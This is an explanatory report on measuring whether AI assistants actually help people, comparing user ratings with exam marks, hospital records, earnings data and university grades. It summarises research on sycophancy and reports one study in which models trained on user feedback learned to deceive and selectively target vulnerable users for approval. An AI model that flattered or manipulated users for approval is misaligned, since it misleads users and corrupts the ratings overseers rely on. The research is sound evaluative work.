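# Administrative and Third-Party Records as Measures of Whether AI Assistance Helps People

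## What makes a record independent of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions, explains, drafts and advises in conversation. People use assistants for help with schoolwork, health worries, legal trouble and their jobs. The obvious way to find out whether the help was any good is to ask them, but researchers can also look at what happened to them afterwards. Schools, hospitals, courts and employers record marks, diagnoses, judgments and wages for their own purposes, and researchers can compare the records of people who had an assistant with those of people who did not.

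A student who prepares for an exam with a chatbot may give it a five-star rating that does not match the mark they get weeks later, in a supervised room without the chatbot. *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* reports an experiment in schools in England, where 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages and took tests three days later. Pupils understood and remembered more after taking notes, with or without a language model, than after using the language model alone. Most of them still preferred the language model to note-taking and found it more helpful. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui reports a trial in which university students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.5% for those who had studied without it.

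### Benefit, reports and records

The quantity of interest is *realized benefit*, meaning how much better off a person is because of the assistant, whatever the person thinks of it. Measuring it requires a comparison with how the same person would have fared without the assistant. Nobody can observe that, so every study uses a substitute. A *user report* is what the user says about the help, in a rating, a survey or the conversation itself. A *usage log* is the developer's or platform's own record of who used the assistant and what the user and assistant wrote. A researcher can establish from a log that a student asked forty questions about integrals, but not that the student can now integrate.

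An *administrative record* is data that an institution keeps to do its own work. ADR UK's *What is administrative data?* gives exam results, hospital visits and tax as examples. *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (Hand, 2018) cites the OECD's definition, which adds that the body supplying the data is usually not the person or firm that the data describe. The broader term *third-party record* covers any record of an outcome that comes from someone other than the user, the assistant or its developer. Barcaui's surprise test produced third-party records but not administrative ones, because no institution needed the scores to do its own work.

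A single course can produce a usage log, survey answers and an administrative record. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (Metzger, 2026) describes a German university course in which 314 of 843 active students used an AI tool that marks exercises and comments on them. The usage log held each student's identifier, exercises and points. Sixty-eight users answered a survey, and their average ratings for ease of use, usefulness and perceived learning were between 4.0 and 4.1 on a five-point scale. The final exam supplied the administrative record. Students who scored well on exercises they submitted only once also did better in the exam, but improvement over repeated submissions did not predict the exam result. The first finding is weaker evidence for the tool than it looks, because a high score on a first submission, before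 any feedback, is a sign that the student already knows the material, and Metzger's adjustments for prior knowledge and effort may not remove all of that effect.

### Why user reports are weak evidence

A user who judges an assistant relies on the conversation, and the assistant wrote half of it. The difficulty fits in one line:

R = B + I + e

A user's report of benefit combines the realized benefit, whatever the assistant's manner adds to the user's belief in that benefit, and chance error. Surveying more users shrinks the average chance error towards zero, but it does not remove the effect of the assistant's manner. When a developer compares two assistants by their ratings, the gap can therefore reflect differences in both benefit and manner, and no sample size can separate them.

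Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate its user, give the best evidence that independence matters in practice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model left people about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. The 2025 preprint reports a 9% gain in average rated quality. In a separate experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgment, so a warning label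 is unlikely to correct the ratings. The experiment with real conflicts shows that flattery raises ratings. It is less decisive about how much worse off the flattered users were, because no outside record settled who had been right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both user satisfaction and the quality of finished work. They gave one model several sets of instructions, including one that put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet participants who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. In a second study, 198 other people revised emails with feedback from the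 same versions, and an AI grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its accuracy, so participants may have given lower ratings because it was blunt. Either way, satisfaction differed while email quality did not detectably differ, although the ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks.

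Users reward flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose as replies went from critical to affirming, then fell once they became openly sycophantic. Milder flattery still influences users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say they chose it because of how well it understood them, but they were no more likely than people who chose a different assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

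Training can turn this weakness of ratings into a systematic error. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more common. If the score is user approval, a gain in I counts exactly as much as a gain in B, and flattery may be the easier way to raise the score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but average ratings across all users would hardly reveal a problem that affects 2% of them.

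User reports can still be accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some of 211 undergraduates use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic. Access raised their scores on tests without AI, both immediately and a week later. When asked to estimate AI's effect on their scores, students who had been allowed to use it came close to the measured effect, while students without access overestimated how much it would have helped them. The researchers could check these estimates only because they had also tested the students.

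### Four questions about a record

A record is independent of an assistant to the extent that the assistant can change it only by changing the thing that it is a record of. A tutor that raises an exam mark by teaching the student has not compromised the mark. Four questions decide how far a given record meets this standard:

1. Who determines the value?
2. Who writes it down?
3. What does that party gain from it?
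4. Does anyone train or judge the assistant on it?

The answers can differ within a single document. In *Using Administrative Data for Randomized Evaluations*, Feeney, Bauman and colleagues (2015) point out that a birth certificate contains both a weight that a professional measured and a pregnancy history that the mother reported. Validation studies, they note, find the history less reliable. Their example for the third question is insurance claims, where a clinic will report an expensive procedure because it wants the payment, but may leave out a small one that it doubts the insurer will cover.

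The table applies the questions to six common records. The last column is a judgment about what developers are likely to do, and it could change for any of the records.

| Record | Who determines the value? | Who writes it down? | What does that party gain? | Would a developer train or judge an assistant on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework grade | The student, and the assistant if it helped with the work | The teacher | Little, apart from contented students | Easily, since grades arrive within days |
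| Proctored exam | The student alone | An examiner | Little, unless the results decide the school's standing | Quite possibly, for a tutoring product |
| Doctor's note | The patient's account and the doctor's findings | The doctor, sometimes with AI software | Support for billing and a defence against complaints | Possibly, for a health assistant |
| Death certificate | The death itself; a doctor or coroner for the cause | A doctor or coroner, then a registrar | Next to nothing | Hardly ever |
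| Court judgment | The judge, partly on papers that the assistant may have drafted | The court | Nothing from either side's winning | Possibly, for a legal assistant |
| Payroll entry | The employer and the worker, through pay and hours | The employer | Correct taxes, and at times a reason to understate pay | Rarely, since wages move slowly |

Coursework and exams differ mainly on the first question, and a study at Carnegie Mellon University isolates that difference. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 155 mathematics students early access to an AI tutor. Course staff graded both the homework and the midterm exams, so the second and third questions have the same answer for both. While only the early group had the tutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher, after adjustment for earlier homework. The difference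 disappeared once everybody had access. Midterm scores, which students earned without AI, did not differ significantly between the groups at any point, though a study of this size could miss a modest gain. The homework grades alone would have suggested a clear success.

Independence is a matter of degree. A doctor's note is harder for an assistant to influence than a star rating but easier than a death certificate, because part of the note repeats what the patient said, and the patient may have talked to the assistant first. If AI software also drafts the note, its independence has to be reassessed.

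### Independence is not validity

Validity here means how closely a record follows the benefit being measured. A death certificate is about as independent as a record can be, but it has almost no validity for most advice. Help with a cover letter, a tax form or a quarrel between sisters will not change anyone's date of death, and even good medical advice would need an enormous number of users before its effect appeared in death records. User reports have high validity but little independence. Users know directly about relief, reassurance and an hour saved, which leave few traces in any institution's files, but the assistant influences their reports more than it influences any other record.

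A record can also be independent and about the right subject but too coarse to show whether the assistant helped. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, Roark, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 44 medical students prepare one case with a custom chatbot and another without it, and 77% reported clearer reasoning. The later check came from an end-of-block exam independent of the chatbot, but it consisted of only two multiple-choice questions per case, and 26 of the 44 students scored the same on both cases. The difference in scores fell just short of statistical significance. Because the measure was so coarse, this result neither confirms nor contradicts the students' impression.

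### Three uses of a record

Researchers who use a record as the outcome of a study need a fair comparison as well as an independent record, because people who choose to use an assistant differ from people who do not. Random assignment solves this problem by assigning the assistant by chance, so any other differences between the groups, such as in motivation or ability, are due to luck.

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the effect of being offered the assistant, whether or not the person used it. It is the average outcome of everyone who was offered the assistant minus the average outcome of everyone who wasn't. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, it was 7.2 percentage points on the immediate test. About 70% of the students with permission to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. If permission affected results only through AI use, the average effect on those who used it was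 about 7.2 ÷ 0.7, or 10 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, a null result can mean little. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) randomly encouraged some econometrics students at a Chilean university to use a course chatbot and took their exam grades from administrative records. Encouragement raised reported use by only 11 percentage points and left midterm grades unchanged. If the chatbot had raised those extra users' grades by half a standard deviation, the intention-to-treat effect would have been about 0.055 standard deviations, far too small to detect among 303 students. A second experiment, which sent students advice on using the chatbot as a tutor, raised final-exam grades by 0.21 standard deviations and perceived usefulness by 0.38, so the records and the students' own reports changed in the same direction.

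When researchers cannot assign an AI assistant at random, they often use *difference-in-differences*. They take the change over time in a group exposed to AI and subtract the change over the same period in a group without it. This measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this method to compare mathematics problems that AI solves easily with problems it does not, before and after ChatGPT's release. In supervised tests, students' retention on the AI-solvable problems fell relative to the others. In unsupervised tests it rose, and the odds of a correct answer increased by 85% in total. Students' use of AI during the unsupervised tests could explain both results, while a general decline in their ability could not, so the supervised scores are more credible.

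The second use is monitoring, in which a university or health service that has already deployed an assistant can watch its records for signs of harm or benefit. By then there is often no control group, and the developer keeps the versions after which the figures improved. The fourth question starts to matter here even if the record is never used in training.

The third use is as a training signal, where the developer adjusts the model directly to raise the recorded value. An exam mark is a better target than a star rating, but it does not stay independent once the model is trained to raise it. Feeney and colleagues note that high-stakes testing led schools to boost scores artificially, and that a separate test by researchers may then measure learning more accurately than the schools' records. Similarly, a developer who trains a tutor on exam marks needs a measure that was not used in training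 to find out whether the students know more mathematics.

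## Are recorded outcomes less biased than what people report?

Medical researchers have worked on this question for decades. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may feel better, or say they do, whether or not the drug works. The usual protection is *blinding*, which means keeping patients, their doctors or those assessing the results from knowing who received which treatment. Many trials cannot be blinded, because people know when they are receiving psychotherapy or using an AI assistant. If this knowledge distorts opinions but not deaths or laboratory results, unblinded trials should exaggerate the benefit on outcomes that depend on judgement and get the others about right.

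### Blinded and unblinded trials compared

Researchers test this with large collections of meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools trials of the same treatment, and where it contains both blinded and unblinded trials, researchers can compare the two. They express the result as a ratio of odds ratios (ROR):

ROR = odds ratio in unblinded trials ÷ odds ratio in blinded trials

The odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome among treated patients divided by the odds in the comparison group. If blinded trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.80 and unblinded trials give 0.60, the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, which means the unblinded trials make the drug look better. An ROR of 1 means that blinding made no difference.

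Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, examined 1,346 trials in 146 meta-analyses. Savović, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, combined seven collections into one of 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. Of these, 104 meta-analyses with 1,057 trials included trials both with and without double blinding. Double blinding usually means that patients and at least one other group did not know which treatment was given. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, assembled 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses and looked separately at the blinding of patients, healthcare staff and outcome assessors.

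| Study | Who was not blinded | Outcome | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Anyone | Subjective | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) |
| Wood and colleagues | Anyone | Objective | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) |
| Savović and colleagues | No double blinding, or unclear | All | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) |
| Savović and colleagues | No double blinding, or unclear | Subjective | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Patients | Reported by patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
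| Moustgaard and colleagues | Healthcare staff | Staff decisions, such as readmission | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Outcome assessors | Subjective, judged by assessors | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

The 2008 and 2012 studies both fit the prediction. Savović and colleagues also found little evidence of bias for deaths and other objective outcomes, but they reused some of the data that Wood and colleagues had analysed, so their study is not an independent confirmation. They also found that the bias varies a great deal from one trial to the next. By their estimates for subjective outcomes, the ROR for a single unblinded trial could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6, so a standard adjustment cannot correct the result of such a trial.

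Moustgaard and colleagues expected the same pattern but found the opposite order when they sorted assessors' outcomes by how much judgement each one required. The ROR rose from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, though the intervals overlap widely.

Imprecision accounts for part of the disagreement. The estimate most relevant to AI assistants is for patients who report their own outcomes, and only 33 of the 132 trials behind it blinded their patients. Its interval includes both the 0.75 from the 2008 study and no effect. The estimate for outcome assessors is harder to reconcile with the earlier work because its interval does not go below 0.86.

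Confounding is another possible reason. Trials that blind their assessors also tend to be better run in other ways, which may explain some of the apparent effect of blinding in the older studies. Wood and colleagues found that trials that failed to conceal which treatment the next patient would get exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes (ROR 0.69) much more than on objective ones (0.91). Moustgaard and colleagues point out that concealment should in theory matter equally for both, so the difference hints at confounding. Still, when Savović and colleagues adjusted for such flaws, the ratios for blinding changed only modestly. Confounding can also hide a bias. Trials under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits, which would push the ROR back towards 1. Trials in which patients guess their treatment partway through would have the same effect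 on the ROR.

Comparisons inside a single trial largely avoid this problem. Moustgaard and colleagues cite three reviews of 51 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The reviews found that blinding had a clear effect, and in one, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios for subjective outcomes by 36% on average. Another review covered 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. Unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by a large amount, 0.56 standard deviations. The figure was 0.63 for acupuncture and 0.17 for other treatments (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*). Few trials use these designs, so the results may not hold for medicine in general.

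The evidence supports a modest version of the prediction. In some settings, people who know which treatment was given exaggerate its benefit, though the average amount is uncertain. None of the three large collections shows a clear exaggeration for objective outcomes. However, "objective" and "recorded" are different categories. Savović and colleagues classed deaths from a specific cause as subjective, although every death certificate gives a cause. They classed caesarean sections as objective, although a doctor or patient decides to have one. Hospital records contain many such decisions, so it is mildly reassuring that the 2020 study found no average bias in them.

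### Emergency visits in Oregon

In Oregon, researchers compared survey answers with hospital records of the same events. In 2008 the state had a waiting list of almost 90,000 people for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and drew about 30,000 names by lottery. In *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014) matched emergency records from twelve Portland-area hospitals to 24,646 people on the list. Over 18 months, 34.5% of the people who had not won the lottery visited an emergency department. Medicaid raised that share by 7.0 percentage points and the average number of visits by 0.41, from 1.02. These are effects on people who gained coverage through the lottery. Winning increased coverage by only about 25 percentage points, so winning itself raised the share with a visit by about 1.7 points (the intention-to-treat effect).

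The same research project had already asked participants about emergency visits and found no statistically significant change, with estimates of 2.2 percentage points in a mail survey and 5.4 in interviews. But the mail survey covered six months and the interviews twelve, and the respondents were not the same group as the people in the hospital data. Taubman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the same people over the same months.

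| People and period | Source | Control group with any visit | Effect of Medicaid on that share | Effect on number of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,239 people, 6 months | Mail survey | 25.6% | 0.0 points | −0.05 |
| 7,239 people, 6 months | Hospital records | 16.2% | +4.6 points | +0.05 |
| 10,178 people, 12 months | Interview | 40.2% | +6.0 points | +0.15 |
| 10,178 people, 12 months | Hospital records | 26.8% | +6.8 points | +0.35 |

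Much of the contrast between records and surveys disappears in this comparison. Only the increase of 0.35 recorded visits is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The increase in the interviews was 0.20 visits smaller, but that gap is little more than the standard error of either estimate and could be due to chance. The clearest advantage of the records was practical, since they held the date, time and diagnosis of every visit over 18 months, which few respondents could have supplied from memory.

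Self-reports and records differ more on how many people visited an emergency department than on Medicaid's effect. In both comparisons, about 50% more people reported a visit than had one in the records. Some respondents may have misdated a visit or mistaken another clinic for an emergency department. The records could also have missed visits, because they covered only twelve hospitals and the researchers had to match patients by name, date of birth and sex. These figures don't show how much each source of error contributed to the gap. The comparison also provides little evidence about altered judgement, because respondents had to remember whether they went to hospital, not judge whether Medicaid had helped them.

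### How accurate answers can look wrong

Economists have gone further in questioning records. Those who compared survey answers about pay with tax or social insurance records used to assume the records were correct. They regularly found that low earners overstated their pay and high earners understated it, a pattern called mean reversion. Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, dropped that assumption and allowed for false matches, in which a survey answer is joined to somebody else's record. In their Swedish data on 400 people aged 50 and over, this removed most of the mean reversion.

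It is easy to see why. Suppose that everybody answers correctly, but the researchers attach a record of £5,000 to a woman who earned £40,000. She now looks like a low earner who overstates her pay eightfold. If they attach a record of £90,000 to a man who earned £30,000, he looks like a high earner who understates his. When a share *p* of the records are false matches, drawn at random from people with the same spread of earnings, accurate answers have an average apparent error of

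apparent error = −*p* × (recorded earnings − average earnings)

With *p* at 3%, this effect would be small, but real false matches can distort results more than random ones. *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings* (Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated the errors in linked data on 5,971 people in the United Kingdom and 5,662 in Austria. In the British data, typical true earnings were about £18,200 a year, while a typical falsely matched record showed about £3,300. At those values, a 3% rate of false matches is enough to make perfectly accurate answers appear to drift about a fifth of the way towards the average, on a logarithmic scale.

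Bollinger and colleagues also allowed for errors in correctly matched records, such as an employer's mistake. They estimated that about 3% of matches were false in both countries, and found errors in 43% of the correctly matched Austrian records and 32% of the British ones. About 94% of survey answers contained errors, but most were small. The typical error in a record was three to four times as large as an ordinary survey error. The surveys were more reliable as measured by squared correlation with true earnings, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.80 in Austria and 0.82 in Britain, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the records.

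These numbers depend on a statistical model, because nobody observed true earnings. The model treats both sources as correct when they agree almost exactly, and it assumes that the errors follow particular distributions. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, used the same British data with a simpler model and estimated about 7% false matches, more than twice the later figure. They varied the share of people assumed to have error-free earnings from 0.25% to 17%, and the survey remained more reliable than the tax records throughout. The ranking therefore looks more trustworthy than the individual error rates, at least for pay in these countries. A disagreement between a user's answer and a record does not by itself show which is wrong.

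### What the institution needed to know

Even an accurate record contains only what an institution needed for its work. Tax authorities collect the pay that employers declare, so Jenkins and Rios-Avila warn that the British records may miss jobs for which no employer filed the form. Hospitals record charges in order to bill. In Taubman and colleagues' data, seven of the twelve hospitals put the whole cost of an outpatient emergency visit under one heading, and the other five could bill parts of it separately. If Medicaid had led patients to switch hospitals, emergency charges could have changed without any change in care. The researchers checked and found no such switching.

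Diagnoses have a similar limitation. The study sorted visits by urgency using the patient's main diagnosis, which a doctor makes after the examination. A visit for chest pain that turns out to be indigestion may therefore count as a non-emergency, even though going to hospital was sensible. Taubman and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate necessary visits from unnecessary ones.

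It is also unclear whether more visits are good or bad. Nearly three quarters of the increase came from visits that did not require an emergency department. An insurer may regard these as waste, but a patient who finally gets an ear infection treated may be better off. A researcher who finds more emergency visits among users of an AI health assistant would likewise need to know what happened to the patients afterwards to judge whether the increase was good or bad.

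### Benefits that leave no record

Studies of blinding are an imperfect guide to AI assistants, because blinding protects against bias from patients' expectations of a treatment but not against bias from flattery in a conversation. Having somebody else determine and record the outcome removes the bias from flattery as well, but not false matches, gaps in coverage, or the effects of an institution's definitions and incentives. Flattery can still bias the record when the user's own decision creates it, as when someone decides to go to the emergency department after asking an assistant about a symptom.

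Institutional records omit many benefits. Schools test understanding, but landlords do not test whether tenants understand their leases, and hospitals seldom test whether patients understand their diagnoses. Researchers can write their own tests for such cases, but not for comfort. Autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions in line with their values, is just as hard to find in records. A medical record may show that a patient declined surgery, but not whether the patient felt free to choose or whether the choice matched their values. Institutions also have no record of problems that never reached them, such as a quarrel between neighbours that ended before anyone went to court.

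The Oregon experiment illustrates how much a study can miss by ignoring what people say. Medicaid improved people's ratings of their own health, reduced depression and eased financial strain. Participants also reported better access to care and higher-quality care. The researchers found no statistically significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol, long-term blood sugar, employment or earnings. Participants could not be blinded, so gratitude for the insurance may have biased some of their answers. But relief from worry about medical bills is a benefit in its own right, and hospital records would not have shown it.

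Studies of AI assistants therefore still need user reports, and researchers can collect them in ways that limit the assistant's influence. They can ask people with and without the assistant the same questions, some weeks later and without the developer's involvement. They can also ask about the person's life instead of the product, such as how well they are sleeping or whether they know when their rent is due. A user whom the assistant has wrongly reassured will still truthfully report feeling better, so researchers also need a clinical outcome where false reassurance could be dangerous, as with an untreated symptom.

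## What do grades and test scores show about students who use AI?

Schools and universities routinely test what people know, so their records are an obvious place to look for the effects of AI assistants. The three main kinds are grades for unsupervised coursework, marks in supervised exams, and scores on standardized tests.

Coursework includes essays, problem sets, projects and other work that students do on their own. An assistant can produce much of this work, and the teacher grades whatever the student hands in. In a supervised exam without AI, an assistant can change the mark only by changing what the student knows. An outside body sets and scores standardized tests in the same way for many schools. Schools usually supervise these tests too, and the uniform scoring lets researchers compare students whose teachers grade differently. Take-home exams belong with coursework. TechSpot's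 *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that an economics professor at Brown University came to believe that most of the class had used AI to cheat on a take-home midterm.

The final grade for a course usually mixes both kinds of work:

course grade = *w* × coursework mark + (1 − *w*) × exam mark

*w* is the share of the grade that comes from unsupervised work. Suppose AI adds 10 points to every mark for unsupervised work and nothing to exam marks. The overall grade then rises by 6 points in a course where *w* is 0.6, but by only 1 point in a course where *w* is 0.1. If students instead learned the subject from AI, their exam marks would rise too, and the gains in the two courses would be more equal. The large studies of grades compare courses in roughly this way, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

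Universities were using their records to evaluate chatbots by 2017. In a trial published that year, Page and Gehlbach tested a chatbot that texted newly admitted students at Georgia State University about the tasks they had to finish before term. Among students who had committed to the university, those who got the messages were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time. Meyer and colleagues later tested a chatbot that sent reminders and study messages in large courses there, and found some improvement in final grades. Unlike these chatbots, current assistants can write a student's essay, so a better grade no longer implies that the student did the work.

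### More A grades in Texas

*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. An enrolment is one student taking one course, so the number of students is smaller. The university publishes how many students in each class received each grade, and state law requires it to post its syllabuses. Chirikov used a language model to list the tasks in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, written before ChatGPT's release. A course's exposure to AI was the share of those tasks that involved writing or coding.

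After ChatGPT's release, grades rose more in courses with greater exposure to AI, meaning a larger share of writing and coding tasks. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with only such tasks than in courses with none, a difference equal to about 30% of the 2022 share of 44%. The average grade rose by 0.12 more on a four-point scale. Few courses have only writing and coding tasks, and the average exposure was 0.24, for which the same estimate implies a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of As. Across all the courses, that share rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

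News coverage made the change sound larger. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) reported a 30% rise in "excellent" grades in classes where AI is useful, and quoted Chirikov as saying that a C student is now an A student. In the paper, however, the additional As mostly replaced A-minus and B-plus grades, and the share of Cs and lower grades hardly changed. The data cannot show whether any individual student moved from a C to an A, because the university publishes only totals for each class.

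More As could mean that students learned more, or that AI did some of their work. To separate these explanations, Chirikov compared courses by how much homework counted toward the grade. In courses where take-home work made up no more than 30% of the grade, the estimated effect of exposure to AI on the share of As was only 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. In courses with more homework, the effect was 16 points larger. Students who had learned more should have done better in both types of course, so the result suggests that AI was doing some of the homework.

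Grading on a curve could also explain the homework result. Some instructors grade this way, fixing in advance roughly how many students get each grade. If curves are more common in courses that rely on exams, the share of As in those courses would stay flat however much students learned. Chirikov also ran a check with oral presentations, which AI cannot give for a student, and found no significant effect on grades. But that estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so it is compatible with both no effect and an effect of 13 points.

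### Small effects at a Midwestern university

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 138,386 students and 72,730 course offerings at a public university in the American Midwest, from 2016 to 2025. The researchers defined a course's exposure as the share of its 2019 grade that came from work done out of the instructor's sight. A language model extracted these shares from syllabuses, and its average error was about 6 percentage points on 525 syllabuses that people had also coded by hand. The main analysis covers 1,391 courses. Because the records track each student under a code, the researchers could compare the same student's grades in different courses. This guards against the possibility that stronger students moved into the exposed courses, which Chirikov could address only indirectly.

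The pandemic complicates any comparison of grades before and after ChatGPT. Courses moved online in 2020, relied more on take-home work and probably graded more leniently. At this university, grades in fully exposed courses fell by 0.060 points relative to unexposed ones between 2020 and 2022. Nobody knows how much of that gap would have remained in later years if ChatGPT had never appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of AI for the two extremes, and their method amounts to this:

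effect of AI = 0.010 + 0.060 × λ

The symbol λ stands for the share of the pandemic gap that would have remained without AI. If the gap would have closed completely (λ = 0), AI raised the average grade by 0.010 points, which is not statistically significant. If the whole gap would have remained (λ = 1), AI must have offset it, and its effect is a statistically significant 0.071 points after accounting for rounding. The researchers call the evidence "non-robust" because the conclusion depends on an assumption they cannot test.

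Either effect would be small. A B-plus is 0.3 points above a B, and the data rule out an average increase of more than 0.109 points even in a course with no supervised work. Grades overall rose by 0.14 points over the same period.

Average grades could stay the same even if different students earned the good ones. To check for this, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared course grades with scores on the SAT or ACT, standardized tests that many applicants to American universities take. Before the pandemic, each additional 100 points on the SAT was associated with a course grade 0.21 points higher. After ChatGPT's release, this association weakened somewhat across the university, but not detectably more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in other courses. Students' ratings of how much a course had advanced their understanding did not change significantly either.

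Instructors may have limited the effect by adapting. In autumn 2020, unsupervised work made up almost the whole grade in the typical student's courses. The median share had fallen to about 60% by the time ChatGPT appeared and then stayed between 50% and 63%, so instructors did not suddenly return to exams. They may have set harder assignments or graded them more strictly, but a syllabus would not show that.

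### What would reconcile the two studies?

The choice of comparison years explains part of the disagreement. The table shows the estimated effect of full exposure with different baseline years. Chirikov's main analysis uses all the years before ChatGPT, and an additional check starts in 2021. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' two extremes amount to using either the pandemic years or the years before them.

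| Baseline years | Texas: average grade | Midwest: average grade | Texas: share of As | Midwest: share of As |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years before ChatGPT | +0.12 | +0.040 | +13 points | no estimate |
| Pandemic years only (from 2021 in Texas, from 2020 in the Midwest) | +0.10 | +0.071 | +11 points | +3.0 points |
| Years before the pandemic only | no estimate | +0.010 | no estimate | +10.7 points |

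With pandemic years as the baseline, the average grades look similar, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The shares of A grades are much further apart. They are close only if the Midwestern figure uses the years before the pandemic as its baseline, but then the average grades disagree. The share of As in exposed courses at the Midwestern university had also been rising since 2016, so some of the 10.7 points probably has nothing to do with AI.

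The two definitions of exposure also classify courses differently. Under the Texas definition, an essay written in an exam hall counts as exposed and a take-home chemistry problem set does not, while under the Midwestern definition the reverse is true. Chirikov's results suggest that both the type of work and where students do it matter, since grades rose in courses where students did a lot of writing or coding, much of it at home. A better measure would be the share of the grade that comes from unsupervised writing and coding. If AI is doing students' work, that measure should predict the rise in grades at both universities better than either existing one. Researchers could test this with the syllabuses and grades they already have, using the same baseline years for both universities.

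Even then, the comparison would be a difference-in-differences, which assumes parallel trends. Both studies checked for diverging trends before ChatGPT, but such checks can miss sizable differences. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculate that their tests had only a 50% chance of detecting a steady drift large enough to create a false effect of 0.121 points, about the size of Chirikov's estimate. Separate homework and exam marks for each student would be more informative than any further refinement of final grades.

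### Later performance at an Israeli university

If students let AI do their work in the first year, they may struggle later in courses where they cannot use it. In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) looked for this effect in the records of about 37,000 students at an Israeli university. They called a course AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade came from coursework, take-home exams or presentations, and AI-incompatible if at most 10% did. They excluded courses in between.

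Grades in the AI-compatible courses rose by about 1.0 point out of 100 in the first academic year after ChatGPT's release and by 1.5 points in the second, relative to AI-incompatible courses. The chance of failing fell by about 30%. Many students were not yet using AI in the first year, and Hausman and colleagues estimated the effect on those who were at 3.5 points. They found no significant effect in courses with curved grading, which shows how a curve can hide a change in students' work.

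Two problems weaken these estimates. When Hausman and colleagues matched each AI-compatible course with a similar AI-incompatible one, the effects shrank to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and the second-year effects were no longer significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also point out that a course could change category from one year to the next. Average grades were 90 in AI-compatible courses and 84 in the others, so an instructor who replaced an exam with an essay might have raised grades without any help from AI.

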